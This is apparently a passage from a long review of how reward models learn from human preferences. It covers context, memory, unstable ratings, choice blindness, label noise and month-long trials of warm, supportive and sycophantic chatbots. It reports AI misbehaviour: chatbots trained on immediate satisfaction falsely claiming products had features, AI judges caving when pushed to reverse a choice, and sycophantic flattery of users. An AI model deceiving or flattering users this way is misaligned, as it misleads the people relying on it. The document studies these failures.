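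One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. In one scenario, a pupil in a nutrition class needs facts about health and history, which suits an answer that mentions vitamin C and the Canadian who invented the topping. In the other, the pupil is preparing for a business competition and needs information about the effect on the food industry, which suits an answer that discusses sales. People who checked 100 examples agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time when they saw the criterion and 95% when they saw the scenario.

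Every pair appears once with each context, so a model that ignores the context is right half the time. The table gives the accuracy of four models on 1,000 test pairs whose prompts did not appear in training.

| Model | With the criterion | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Small reward model before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% |
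| The same model after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The fine-tuned model was trained further on about 34,000 examples, many of them built in the same way, so some of the gain may come from adapting to GPT-4's style of writing contexts. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on a dataset from other researchers, in which system prompts describe what the user wants. This gain is smaller, but it suggests that the model learned something about using context in general.

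Models can also fail to use the context they are given. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to conversations from Chatbot Arena, saying that they were looking for bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. A model that follows this instruction should mostly reverse its choices. One widely used reward model still agreed with the original choices of the site's visitors 72% of the time, compared with 77% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72% to 39%, and the fine-tuned model's from 77% to 52%. The instruction is artificial, but failing to use context would be dangerous when an unusual medical condition should reverse the usual ranking of answers.

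### Inferring a new person's reward from examples

Users rarely write down their criteria, but their past choices may reveal them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) puts a person's earlier choices into the reward model's prompt and has the model predict the next one. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it doesn't need to be retrained for a new user.

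Sun and colleagues argue that choices alone are not enough for this. They assume that each option has known features and that each person weights those features differently. They prove that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, keeps making errors for some people even with unlimited examples. The network averages the examples and converts the average into weights with a fixed linear rule. But the rate at which people choose the option they prefer levels off as their preference gets stronger, so no single linear rule can be right for everyone.

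Like Kaufmann and colleagues, they propose to record how long people take to choose. Sun and colleagues assume that a person gathers evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the difference in reward is larger. Let d be the difference in reward, and count a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1. Then

average choice = 2σ(d) − 1,
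average time = (2σ(d) − 1) / (2d),

and dividing the choice by the time gives 2d, which is proportional to the difference in reward. With d at 4, people pick the better option 98.2% of the time, and with d at 8 they pick it 99.97% of the time. It would take hundreds of choices to tell these two cases apart, but the average time falls by nearly half.

Sun and colleagues' simulations suggest that networks trained only on the choices of some kinds of people adapt badly to other kinds. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted 92.5% of choices for the kinds of people it had trained on and 69.4% for a new kind. With response times added, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%. The paper calls adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", which is too strong. Its proof covers one simplified network, and under the same assumptions an ordinary logistic regression on enough of a person's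 choices would recover that person's preference weights.

Real people's choices were harder to predict. In an existing dataset, 42 people had chosen between pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. With 16 examples from people outside the training data, GPT-2 predicted 63.1% of choices without response times and 70.5% with them. With four examples, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%.

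Choosing snacks is a narrow task, and participants had already rated every food, so the researchers knew the relevant features. A chatbot's developer would have to find out which features of a tax answer or a condolence letter matter to the user. The theory also averages the response times of several people who share a reward, whereas a personal assistant has only one user. Sun and colleagues expect response times to be hard to collect in practice.

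### Answers that draw on a person's memories

Many assistants now store facts about their users, which is the most direct way to supply missing context. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer answers that use these facts. Unusually, the users themselves judged the answers. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that produced a profile of them and a list of their recent questions. They also added events from the past month. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine of these memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered the question twice, once with the memories and once without.

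Participants saw the two answers side by side and rated which one they would rather receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". After removing careless or incomplete work, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people. They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
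|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under the ordinary instruction in the middle row, the difference is small enough to be chance. Which model wrote the answers mattered more. With that instruction, people preferred Claude's answers with memories by 48.1% to 36.5% and GPT-5.2's by 44.1% to 34.9%, but preferred Gemini's answers without them by 59.5% to 30.7%. So the same kind of information can help or annoy people depending on how a model includes it in its answers.

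Two cases show how hard it is to predict whether a person will prefer an answer that uses memories about them. One person asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memories, the assistant had to ask what "them" meant. With memories, it used a note about a Spider-Man trilogy and suggested one film a night. The person slightly preferred the answer with memories. Another person asked when to work on a presentation they had to finish. With memories, the assistant suggested noon, because the person's profile gave this as their most productive time. The person much preferred the answer without memories and did not explain why.

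The researchers picked the 15 pairs per person in which memories changed the answer most, and told participants that the answers differed in their use of memory. Both choices draw attention to personalization, so the percentages don't show how often memory helps in ordinary use. Each judgement also covered a single answer, and a memory that seems intrusive in one answer might save the user a lot of explaining over a month.

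Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. They stuck with their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested reward models only on the 291 pairs with a clear preference.

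| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always pick the answer without memories | 55.0% |
| Existing reward model that sees the memories | 52.9% |
| Existing reward model that does not see them | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge with written criteria | 59.6% |
| Purpose-built reward model | 72.8% |

The existing reward model did worse when it was given the memories. It picked the answer that used them 81% of the time, compared with 20% without them. People had picked that answer in only 45% of these pairs. GPT-5.2 also picked it too often, 67% of the time. Both apparently favored an answer for using a memory, whether or not the memory improved it.

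To build the better model, the researchers had a language model read some of the judgements, propose reasons for them, and condense those reasons into 12 features. They then fitted a weight for each feature, always testing on people whose judgements were not used in the fitting. People tended to prefer the answer with memories when the memories were relevant to the question and supported what the answer assumed about them. But the two largest weights were for having more headings and for being longer. The three memory features alone predicted 62.5% of choices, and the other nine predicted 67.0%.

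The improvement over the 55% baseline looks larger than it is. By the study's counts, a rule that picked the answer with memories for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and the one without for Gemini, would have been right for 64% of the pairs. The new reward model's 72.8% accuracy is close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own clear choices, but 46 repeated judgements are too few to estimate that rate to within ten points. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did not train an assistant against the new reward model, so it is unclear whether such training would make the assistant use memories better or just write longer answers with more headings.

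### Which judgements improve with more data

If reward models fell short only because they were too small or had too few comparisons to learn from, larger models and more data should improve every kind of judgement. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WorldPM* with about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where visitors vote on answers. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, counting the answer with more votes as the winner, and tracked the models' loss on other datasets during training.

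On answers with planted flaws, such as a factual error or a polished reply to the wrong question, the loss fell steadily for models of every size. On questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and programming, the smallest model did not improve on any test, the middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all of them. On preference judgements, whether from Chatbot Arena votes, trained annotators or GPT-4, more data soon stopped helping at any size, and the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters did about equally well.

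Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Early in training, the reward model was right 82% of the time when the winning answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. It then slowly got better at recognising good short answers, which lowered its scores on tests whose judges preferred longer answers. After a correction for length and formatting, the largest model did beat the middle one on the votes and the annotators' ratings. But more training data still did not help, and the correction hardly changed the results for trained annotators, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

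Missing context could also be part of the explanation, as Wang and colleagues suggest, since the people in the tests may have wanted different things from the same answer. Their experiment cannot separate this from the simpler possibility that StackExchange voters have different tastes from the people in the tests.

The votes were still useful for initial training. Wang and colleagues trained the largest model on 7,000 comparisons from human annotators, both with and without training it on the votes first. Training on the votes first raised accuracy from 69.9% to 77.2% on a mathematics test, but only from 64.8% to 66.7% on the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors.

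Another of their results suggests that judgements can carry over between very different subjects. A model trained only on the mathematics section of StackExchange predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as one trained on all sections, at about 63%. This counts against the prediction by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a reward model is unlikely to generalise beyond the context of its training data. However, the model may have carried over only a general sense of what makes an answer clear and competent, which leaves out whatever depends on the person asking.

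### Supplying the context and finding it

One way to read these experiments is that context is missing data that developers can supply. The small reward model of Pitis and colleagues was almost always right when given the criterion, and Anthropic's could usually infer from the request whether helpfulness or caution should come first. A user's past choices can also substitute for a description of the user. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each of five invented users would. Their model predicted 53% of these choices without a profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80% with the real profile.

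The results can also be read to mean that nobody can list in advance what will matter. In the pineapple test, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria and the answers together, so the context specified exactly the point on which the answers differed. Accuracy fell as the context became more general, from 98.5% with a criterion to 96.2% with a scenario and 80% with a profile meant to cover every request. A real assistant usually has something like the profile, and real users are probably less consistent than five characters played by GPT-4.

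Pitis and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model can infer the context, using 1,000 real conversations from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 read each prompt and the two answers, then guessed a context that might explain the user's choice. This raised their model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had chosen, the context it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9%. Some of that increase probably came from the description revealing the choice. But the result also suggests that a few sentences can contain most of the information a reward model needs, and that GPT-4 could not identify those sentences without seeing the choice.

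The evidence so far supports supplying context when somebody already knows which facts matter, such as a nut allergy or a user's level of education. It is much weaker for an assistant that has to pick the relevant facts from everything it has stored about a person. In the memory study, the existing reward model performed worse when given real facts about real users, until the researchers had data on how people wanted those facts used. Even that data would not have settled every case, because the people who changed their minds after three days saw the same question and the same two answers. Either something outside the record had changed or they had no firm preference to begin with.

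## Studies that ask people for the same judgement twice

Most preference datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so developers cannot tell whether the rater would have made the same choice the next day. Researchers can find out by asking the same person the same question again after minutes or days, which is called a test-retest design. Response instability is how often the answer changes.

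People change their answers for different reasons. A rater may misread one of the texts or click the wrong button. A rater with no settled view may make one up while reading, and make up a different one next time. Others had a settled view and changed it because they learned something, thought about the matter more or, if they are regular users, were influenced by the assistant.

When someone answers the same question differently the second time, a single repeat does not show whether they slipped, changed their view, or formed a view on the spot each time. Varying the repeats helps. Slips should be about as common after ten minutes as after a week, so if disagreement grows with the gap, some people's views have probably changed. If answers shift in a predictable direction when researchers reword the question or ask for a price instead of a choice, people are probably forming their views from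 whatever the question brings to mind.

Reward learning can still work when people sometimes change their answers. Suppose someone picks answer A over answer B with probability p each time, independently of earlier choices. Two of their choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.8, this is 68%, the same as the repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The Bradley-Terry model can represent such a person, because an 80% choice rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. Reward learning becomes difficult when the choice rate depends on how or when somebody asks.

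### Preferences that people construct while answering

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences while answering. He was writing about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those between jobs, homes or surgical treatments. Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two ways of asking about the same options produce opposite rankings when they should produce the same one.

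Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced preference reversals with simple bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average. The 173 students first chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of the students, 73% put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

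| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Random carelessness cannot explain these figures. Suppose students had one true preference for each pair and sometimes gave the wrong answer by accident, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. If p is the share of true preferences that favour the safe bet, the table implies that

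p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031) ≈ 0.29,

which is impossible, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, and the chance of winning influences them more.

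In a later experiment with real payouts, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but had also priced the long shot higher all three times. A developer would learn opposite rewards from the student's choices and prices. Repeating either question would not have exposed this conflict, because the student answered each one consistently.

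According to Slovic, people give more weight to whatever they regard as most important when they choose between options than when they put a value on each one. In one study of two road safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure, such as the cost, to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. This complicates Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. The amounts may show how strong a preference is, but people may also judge differently when they think about money, and neither choosing nor pricing obviously reveals their true preference.

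Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Exoskeleton wearers also get feedback, but people who rate a chatbot's advice rarely learn how it turned out.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that judgements of chatbot answers also depended on the method used to collect them. They had 33 computer science students rate answers from Anthropic's early dataset on a scale from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compare the same answers in pairs, with the option of reporting no preference. A student's ratings matched that student's own comparison for only 60% of the pairs. Most mismatches involved a tie under one method, but in 12% of pairs the two methods favoured opposite answers. Two different students comparing the same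 pair agreed about as often (59%), but chose opposite answers more often (19%).

### Choosing between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), they asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient:

- number of dependent children
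- years of life that the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
- weekly working hours after the transplant
- alcoholic drinks per day before the diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- level of obesity
- chance that the body would reject the kidney

Each session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were 45 hours apart on average. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks.

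Six cases appeared twice in every session, so each person judged each of them 6 to 10 times. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the patients so that people would not recognise the repeated cases. In the easiest cases, nearly all the facts favoured one patient. In one of the hardest, patient A had waited nine years to B's seven, could work longer hours, was of normal weight and had no criminal record, while B was underweight and had committed two violent crimes. But B had four children to A's two, would gain 15 years of life instead of 10, did not drink and was less likely to reject the kidney.

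Keswani and colleagues repeatedly asked people to choose between the same two patients, and counted how often they departed from their own usual choice. The average ranged from 6% to 20%, and was higher in cases with more trade-offs. Someone who tossed a coin every time would have a rate of about 34% to 38%, rather than 50%, because whichever patient won more tosses would count as the usual choice. In the hardest cases, people therefore departed from their usual choice more than half as often as someone choosing at random would.

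People changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that a case was close for them, when they took more of the facts into account, and when they deliberated longer, so the changes were not just slips. This does not prove that the values at stake are incommensurable, since the Bradley-Terry model also predicts inconsistent answers when two patients have nearly equal rewards. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could use the small-improvement test, making one patient in a hard case a slightly stronger candidate and checking whether people's answers become consistent.

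To look for lasting changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which slips alone would not explain. This correlation was weak (−0.12), but people differed a lot. One group of 147 people had stable answers and stable models, and came to rely more and more on the fact they considered most important. Another 153 were unstable in both respects, and the weights they gave to the facts kept shifting.

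People who gave less stable answers were harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because nobody can predict how a wavering person will answer next time. But when the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones, errors for the least stable group grew with time in three of four tests. Errors would have stayed level if people had wavered by a constant amount, so either their views had changed or they had answered more carelessly in later sessions.

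Developers who notice such a change still have to decide which answers to train on. The people with stable answers tended to use fewer facts in later sessions. Their earlier answers are the better guide if they were tired, but the later ones are better if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

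This task was narrower than summarising Reddit posts, because it had a single purpose and the eight facts supplied all the context about the patients. People still gave conflicting answers, apparently because they had not decided how to weigh, for example, two more years of waiting against two more children. As in Wang's example of donated livers, a narrow scope was not enough to make the task suitable for reward learning.

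Doctors who allocate real kidneys might answer more consistently than these members of the public. But the study may also understate how unstable people's answers are, because the sessions spanned two weeks at most and the people who kept coming back may have been unusually conscientious. Two thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions.

### Choices that people do not recognise

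*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people recognise their own choices moments after making them. Fifty crowdworkers each chose the better answer in 20 pairs from Anthropic's early dataset. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. The workers objected in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and first demonstrated it in 2005 by secretly swapping photographs of faces.

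One question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star. A participant picked an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% figure is less troubling for RLHF than it sounds, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary data collection, so the recorded choice is the one the rater made. Wu did not ask anyone to choose again, so the experiment does not measure response instability. In 69 of the 200 cases, the person did not report a swap but gave an explanation that fitted their original choice. The result is more troubling for collecting reasons along with choices, because people readily gave reasons for choices they had not made.

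Wu also measured how much damage wrong labels do by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of Anthropic's 160,800 training comparisons. The average difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers on test pairs fell by half when 16% of the training labels were wrong for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were wrong for one with 2 billion. This suggests that reward learning can tolerate a good deal of random error, which partly supports the method.

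The Bradley-Terry model helps to explain why. If a share s of the labels is wrong, a choice rate of P becomes

P(1 − 2s) + s.

When s is 0.2, a rate of 88% falls to 73%, and the reward gap falls from 2 to 1. But as long as s is below 0.5, the rate stays on the same side of 50%, so with enough data the better answer still gets the higher reward. Halving every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling the closeness penalty, which developers can compensate for.

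When data is limited, wrong labels also change the rankings. With 10% of the labels wrong, the smaller model reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitors accuracy alone would hardly notice the change.

Errors on close calls do more damage than random errors. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model reversed 40% of its rankings, compared with 20% for the same number of random swaps. The kidney study suggests that people waver most on these close pairs. But Wu swapped all of them, and people who were guessing would swap only about half, so ordinary wavering should do less damage.

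AI judges have a different weakness. Wu told 15 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected. But when Wu acknowledged a model's real choice, called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median rate of giving in was 91% among the 13 models with valid results.

### When an answer measures a preference

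Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give three conditions under which a recorded answer is a reasonable measure of a preference:

1. The construct is well defined, meaning that raters share an understanding of what they are judging.
2. Attitudes are stable, so raters have views that persist over time and across contexts.
3. Elicitation is valid, meaning that the wording and the screen do not systematically distort the answers.

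Exoskeleton wearers come close to meeting all three conditions. In the kidney study, the question was clear, but many people lacked stable attitudes. Judgements of a general assistant can fail the first condition, because one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. A test-retest study would not detect this difference if both raters applied their own meaning consistently.

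Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types and want developers to treat each type differently. Their examples come from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Each example shows one person's repeated ratings of the same reply.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demands an answer | A reply to "Hello" rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
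| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A fault in the task or a careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | Train on it, and represent differences between people |

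The researchers classified 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same reply differed by at least 15 points. They counted 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts depend heavily on the judgement of the researchers, who assumed that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. A rater who found a greeting friendly one day and useless the next would count as having no preference.

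Inconsistent raters can affect a majority verdict. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request reworded. People with above-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the others. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the researchers could not have picked out these raters in advance.

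It is less clear whether the new verdicts are better. Someone who calls nearly every prompt extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly remove lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task than giving ratings, and both datasets consist of ratings.

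One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues comes from random utility theory, the family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. These models assume that the value a person sees in an option varies from one occasion to the next, so how often their judgement changes indicates how strong their preference is. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model records as a reward gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such judgements can be defensible when the person is weighing legitimate considerations that depend on the context. But they argue that the model cannot distinguish this case from one where the person has no preference, or one where the choice depends on the wording or order of the answers.

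Xing's proof supports their point, because it shows that habits alone could account for any choice rate. If people habitually pick the answer on the left, developers can remove the effect by randomising the positions. The effect of wording is harder to remove, because every question needs some wording. Pure guessing does less harm than the argument implies, since it only moves the choice rate towards 50% and shrinks the reward gap. The harm is greater when people without a preference share a habit, such as picking the longer answer.

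A state of mind that many raters share could have the same effect as a shared habit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to favour answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. If stress affected a fifth of comparisons and raised the chance of choosing such an answer in those comparisons by 15 percentage points, an even split would become 53% to 47%, giving the comforting answer a reward advantage of 0.12. If the policy initially produced both answers equally often, training with β = 0.1 would make the comforting one more than three times as likely as the other.

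Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Their hypothesis, first published in July 2026, is untested. Most of the evidence that work with such material causes strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they have no direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. A company that employs raters could test the prediction by giving them some of the same comparisons at the beginning and end of a long shift.

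## Trials lasting weeks: how preferences change with use

Researchers can test whether using an assistant changes people's preferences by randomly assigning them to different assistants and following them for weeks. They need to compare groups because a person may answer a repeated question differently for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If the groups' preferences diverge by more than chance would explain, the assistants caused the difference.

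### Four weeks with warm and cold models

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to the language model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of model warmth, to conversations about either personal matters or UK policy, and to a model with or without access to that person's earlier conversations. They set the warmth with a steering vector, a fixed pattern that they added to the model's internal activity or subtracted from it. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings and act as if it were invested in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal.

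After each conversation, people rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm models 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm models and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. If those trends had continued, the difference would have disappeared about twelve sessions later.

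The next table compares the warm and cold models on several measures. The last row comes from the end of the trial, and the others are averages over the month.

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Warm models minus cold models |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
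| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Signs of attachment grew as the appeal of the warm models faded. Sadness at the end of the week rose by 1.9 points per week on average, and faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly reflect that people were about to lose access. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points per week. About 23% of participants liked their model less over time but felt sadder when the conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern.

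Nearly all these measures are self-reports. For a behavioural measure, the researchers let people either finish the study or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. In a separate study of 1,506 people who each had a single session, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. But people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than those between warm and cold models. A single session with a warm model also had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later.

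Talking to a warm model improved people's mood slightly more than talking to a cold one, but this effect faded over the month. After four weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social ties). Access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model.

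### First impressions as training data

Developers typically collect preferences after a single interaction, when a warm style has its largest advantage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such preferences overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. If 10 points of engagingness are worth 1 unit of reward, a warm answer earns 1.1 more reward than a cold one in the first session and 0.4 more in the twentieth. A policy might start out giving both answers equally often and train with a closeness penalty of β = 0.5. It would end up giving the warm answer about 9 times as often as the cold one if trained on the first-session difference, and 2.2 times as often if trained on the twentieth-session difference.

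The helpfulness ratings are more favorable to the method. People rated the warm and cold models about equally helpful at the start, and this did not change significantly over the month. A developer who asked only about helpfulness after one session would therefore have reached the same conclusion about warmth as one who waited four weeks. The error in the example comes from asking how engaging an answer is, and developers can ask a different question instead.

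However, among people who discussed personal matters, helpfulness ratings fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those of people who discussed policy. Each person used only one model, so the trial compared group averages and did not test whether individuals would have kept choosing the same answer.

Ratings can also change because people get used to a model. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots used earlier conversations or a survey about the person, and others had no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot more than personalisation did. The number of earlier sessions is therefore part of a rating's context, and developers could easily record it.

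A stable rating can still be wrong if people never learn how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping chatbots with simulated customers. Each customer needed a certain feature, and only the chatbot could see which of three products had it. A purchase without the feature scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid €800 when a suitable product was available for €600 scored 0.75.

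One group of chatbots trained on how satisfied customers were right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, but the true score of the main model tested, Llama-2-7B, fell below zero, meaning its customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, the model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products had 8K resolution, when none did. Other chatbots trained on feedback that customers gave after seeing a simulated outcome of their purchase. Both satisfaction and the true score rose for these chatbots.

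A language model simulated the customers during training, but people who tried the chatbots in an online study also did better with the ones trained on later feedback. Training this way requires a reasonable simulation of what happens next, which is feasible when a customer asks about a television's resolution but much harder when someone asks for advice about a marriage.

### Emotional support from an AI or a person

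*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice between an AI and a human, which participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial did not make. It reports three short studies with 1,951 people and a month-long study with 981. In the first short study, people only stated their beliefs and their choice. In the next two, they recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

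The analysis of these conversations covered 944 people. Those who talked to the AI after choosing it rated the conversation as more empathetic and enjoyable than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI found it no more empathetic or enjoyable than a human. In an AI judge's ratings, the AI's replies to the two groups did not differ in empathy. People's ratings therefore depended on what they had wanted beforehand, and a reward model trained on the conversations alone would not have that information.

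Talking to the AI also made people more likely to say they would choose an AI over a human stranger in future (70.1%, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human). This effect appeared both in people who had initially wanted an AI and in those who had wanted a human. Participants answered immediately after the conversation, so the effect could have faded within days.

The month-long study, conducted with OpenAI, tested whether preferences also shift over a longer period. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to discuss personal issues, so they could say yes to both.

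| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Daily use alone did not shift preferences, since people who discussed non-personal topics hardly changed theirs. The shift away from humans was also not significantly larger when people chose their topics freely than when they discussed non-personal ones. People whose feelings were validated more in their conversations were more likely to choose an AI at the end. This correlation does not show that validation caused the choice, because people drawn to an AI may also share more feelings with it.

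The groups already differed before the study began: 31.6% of people in one group chose an AI, compared with 20.2% in another. Random assignment would rarely leave such a large gap in groups of this size. More than half of the 2,539 people enrolled were missing from the final analysis, which may have made the groups less comparable. The shift remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, but that adjustment cannot correct for every difference between those who stayed and those who left.

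### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested its effects in five studies with 3,075 people. They instructed GPT-4o either to affirm the user's views or to stay neutral, and in two studies they added a version that challenged the user. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

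| People | Task | Main findings | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
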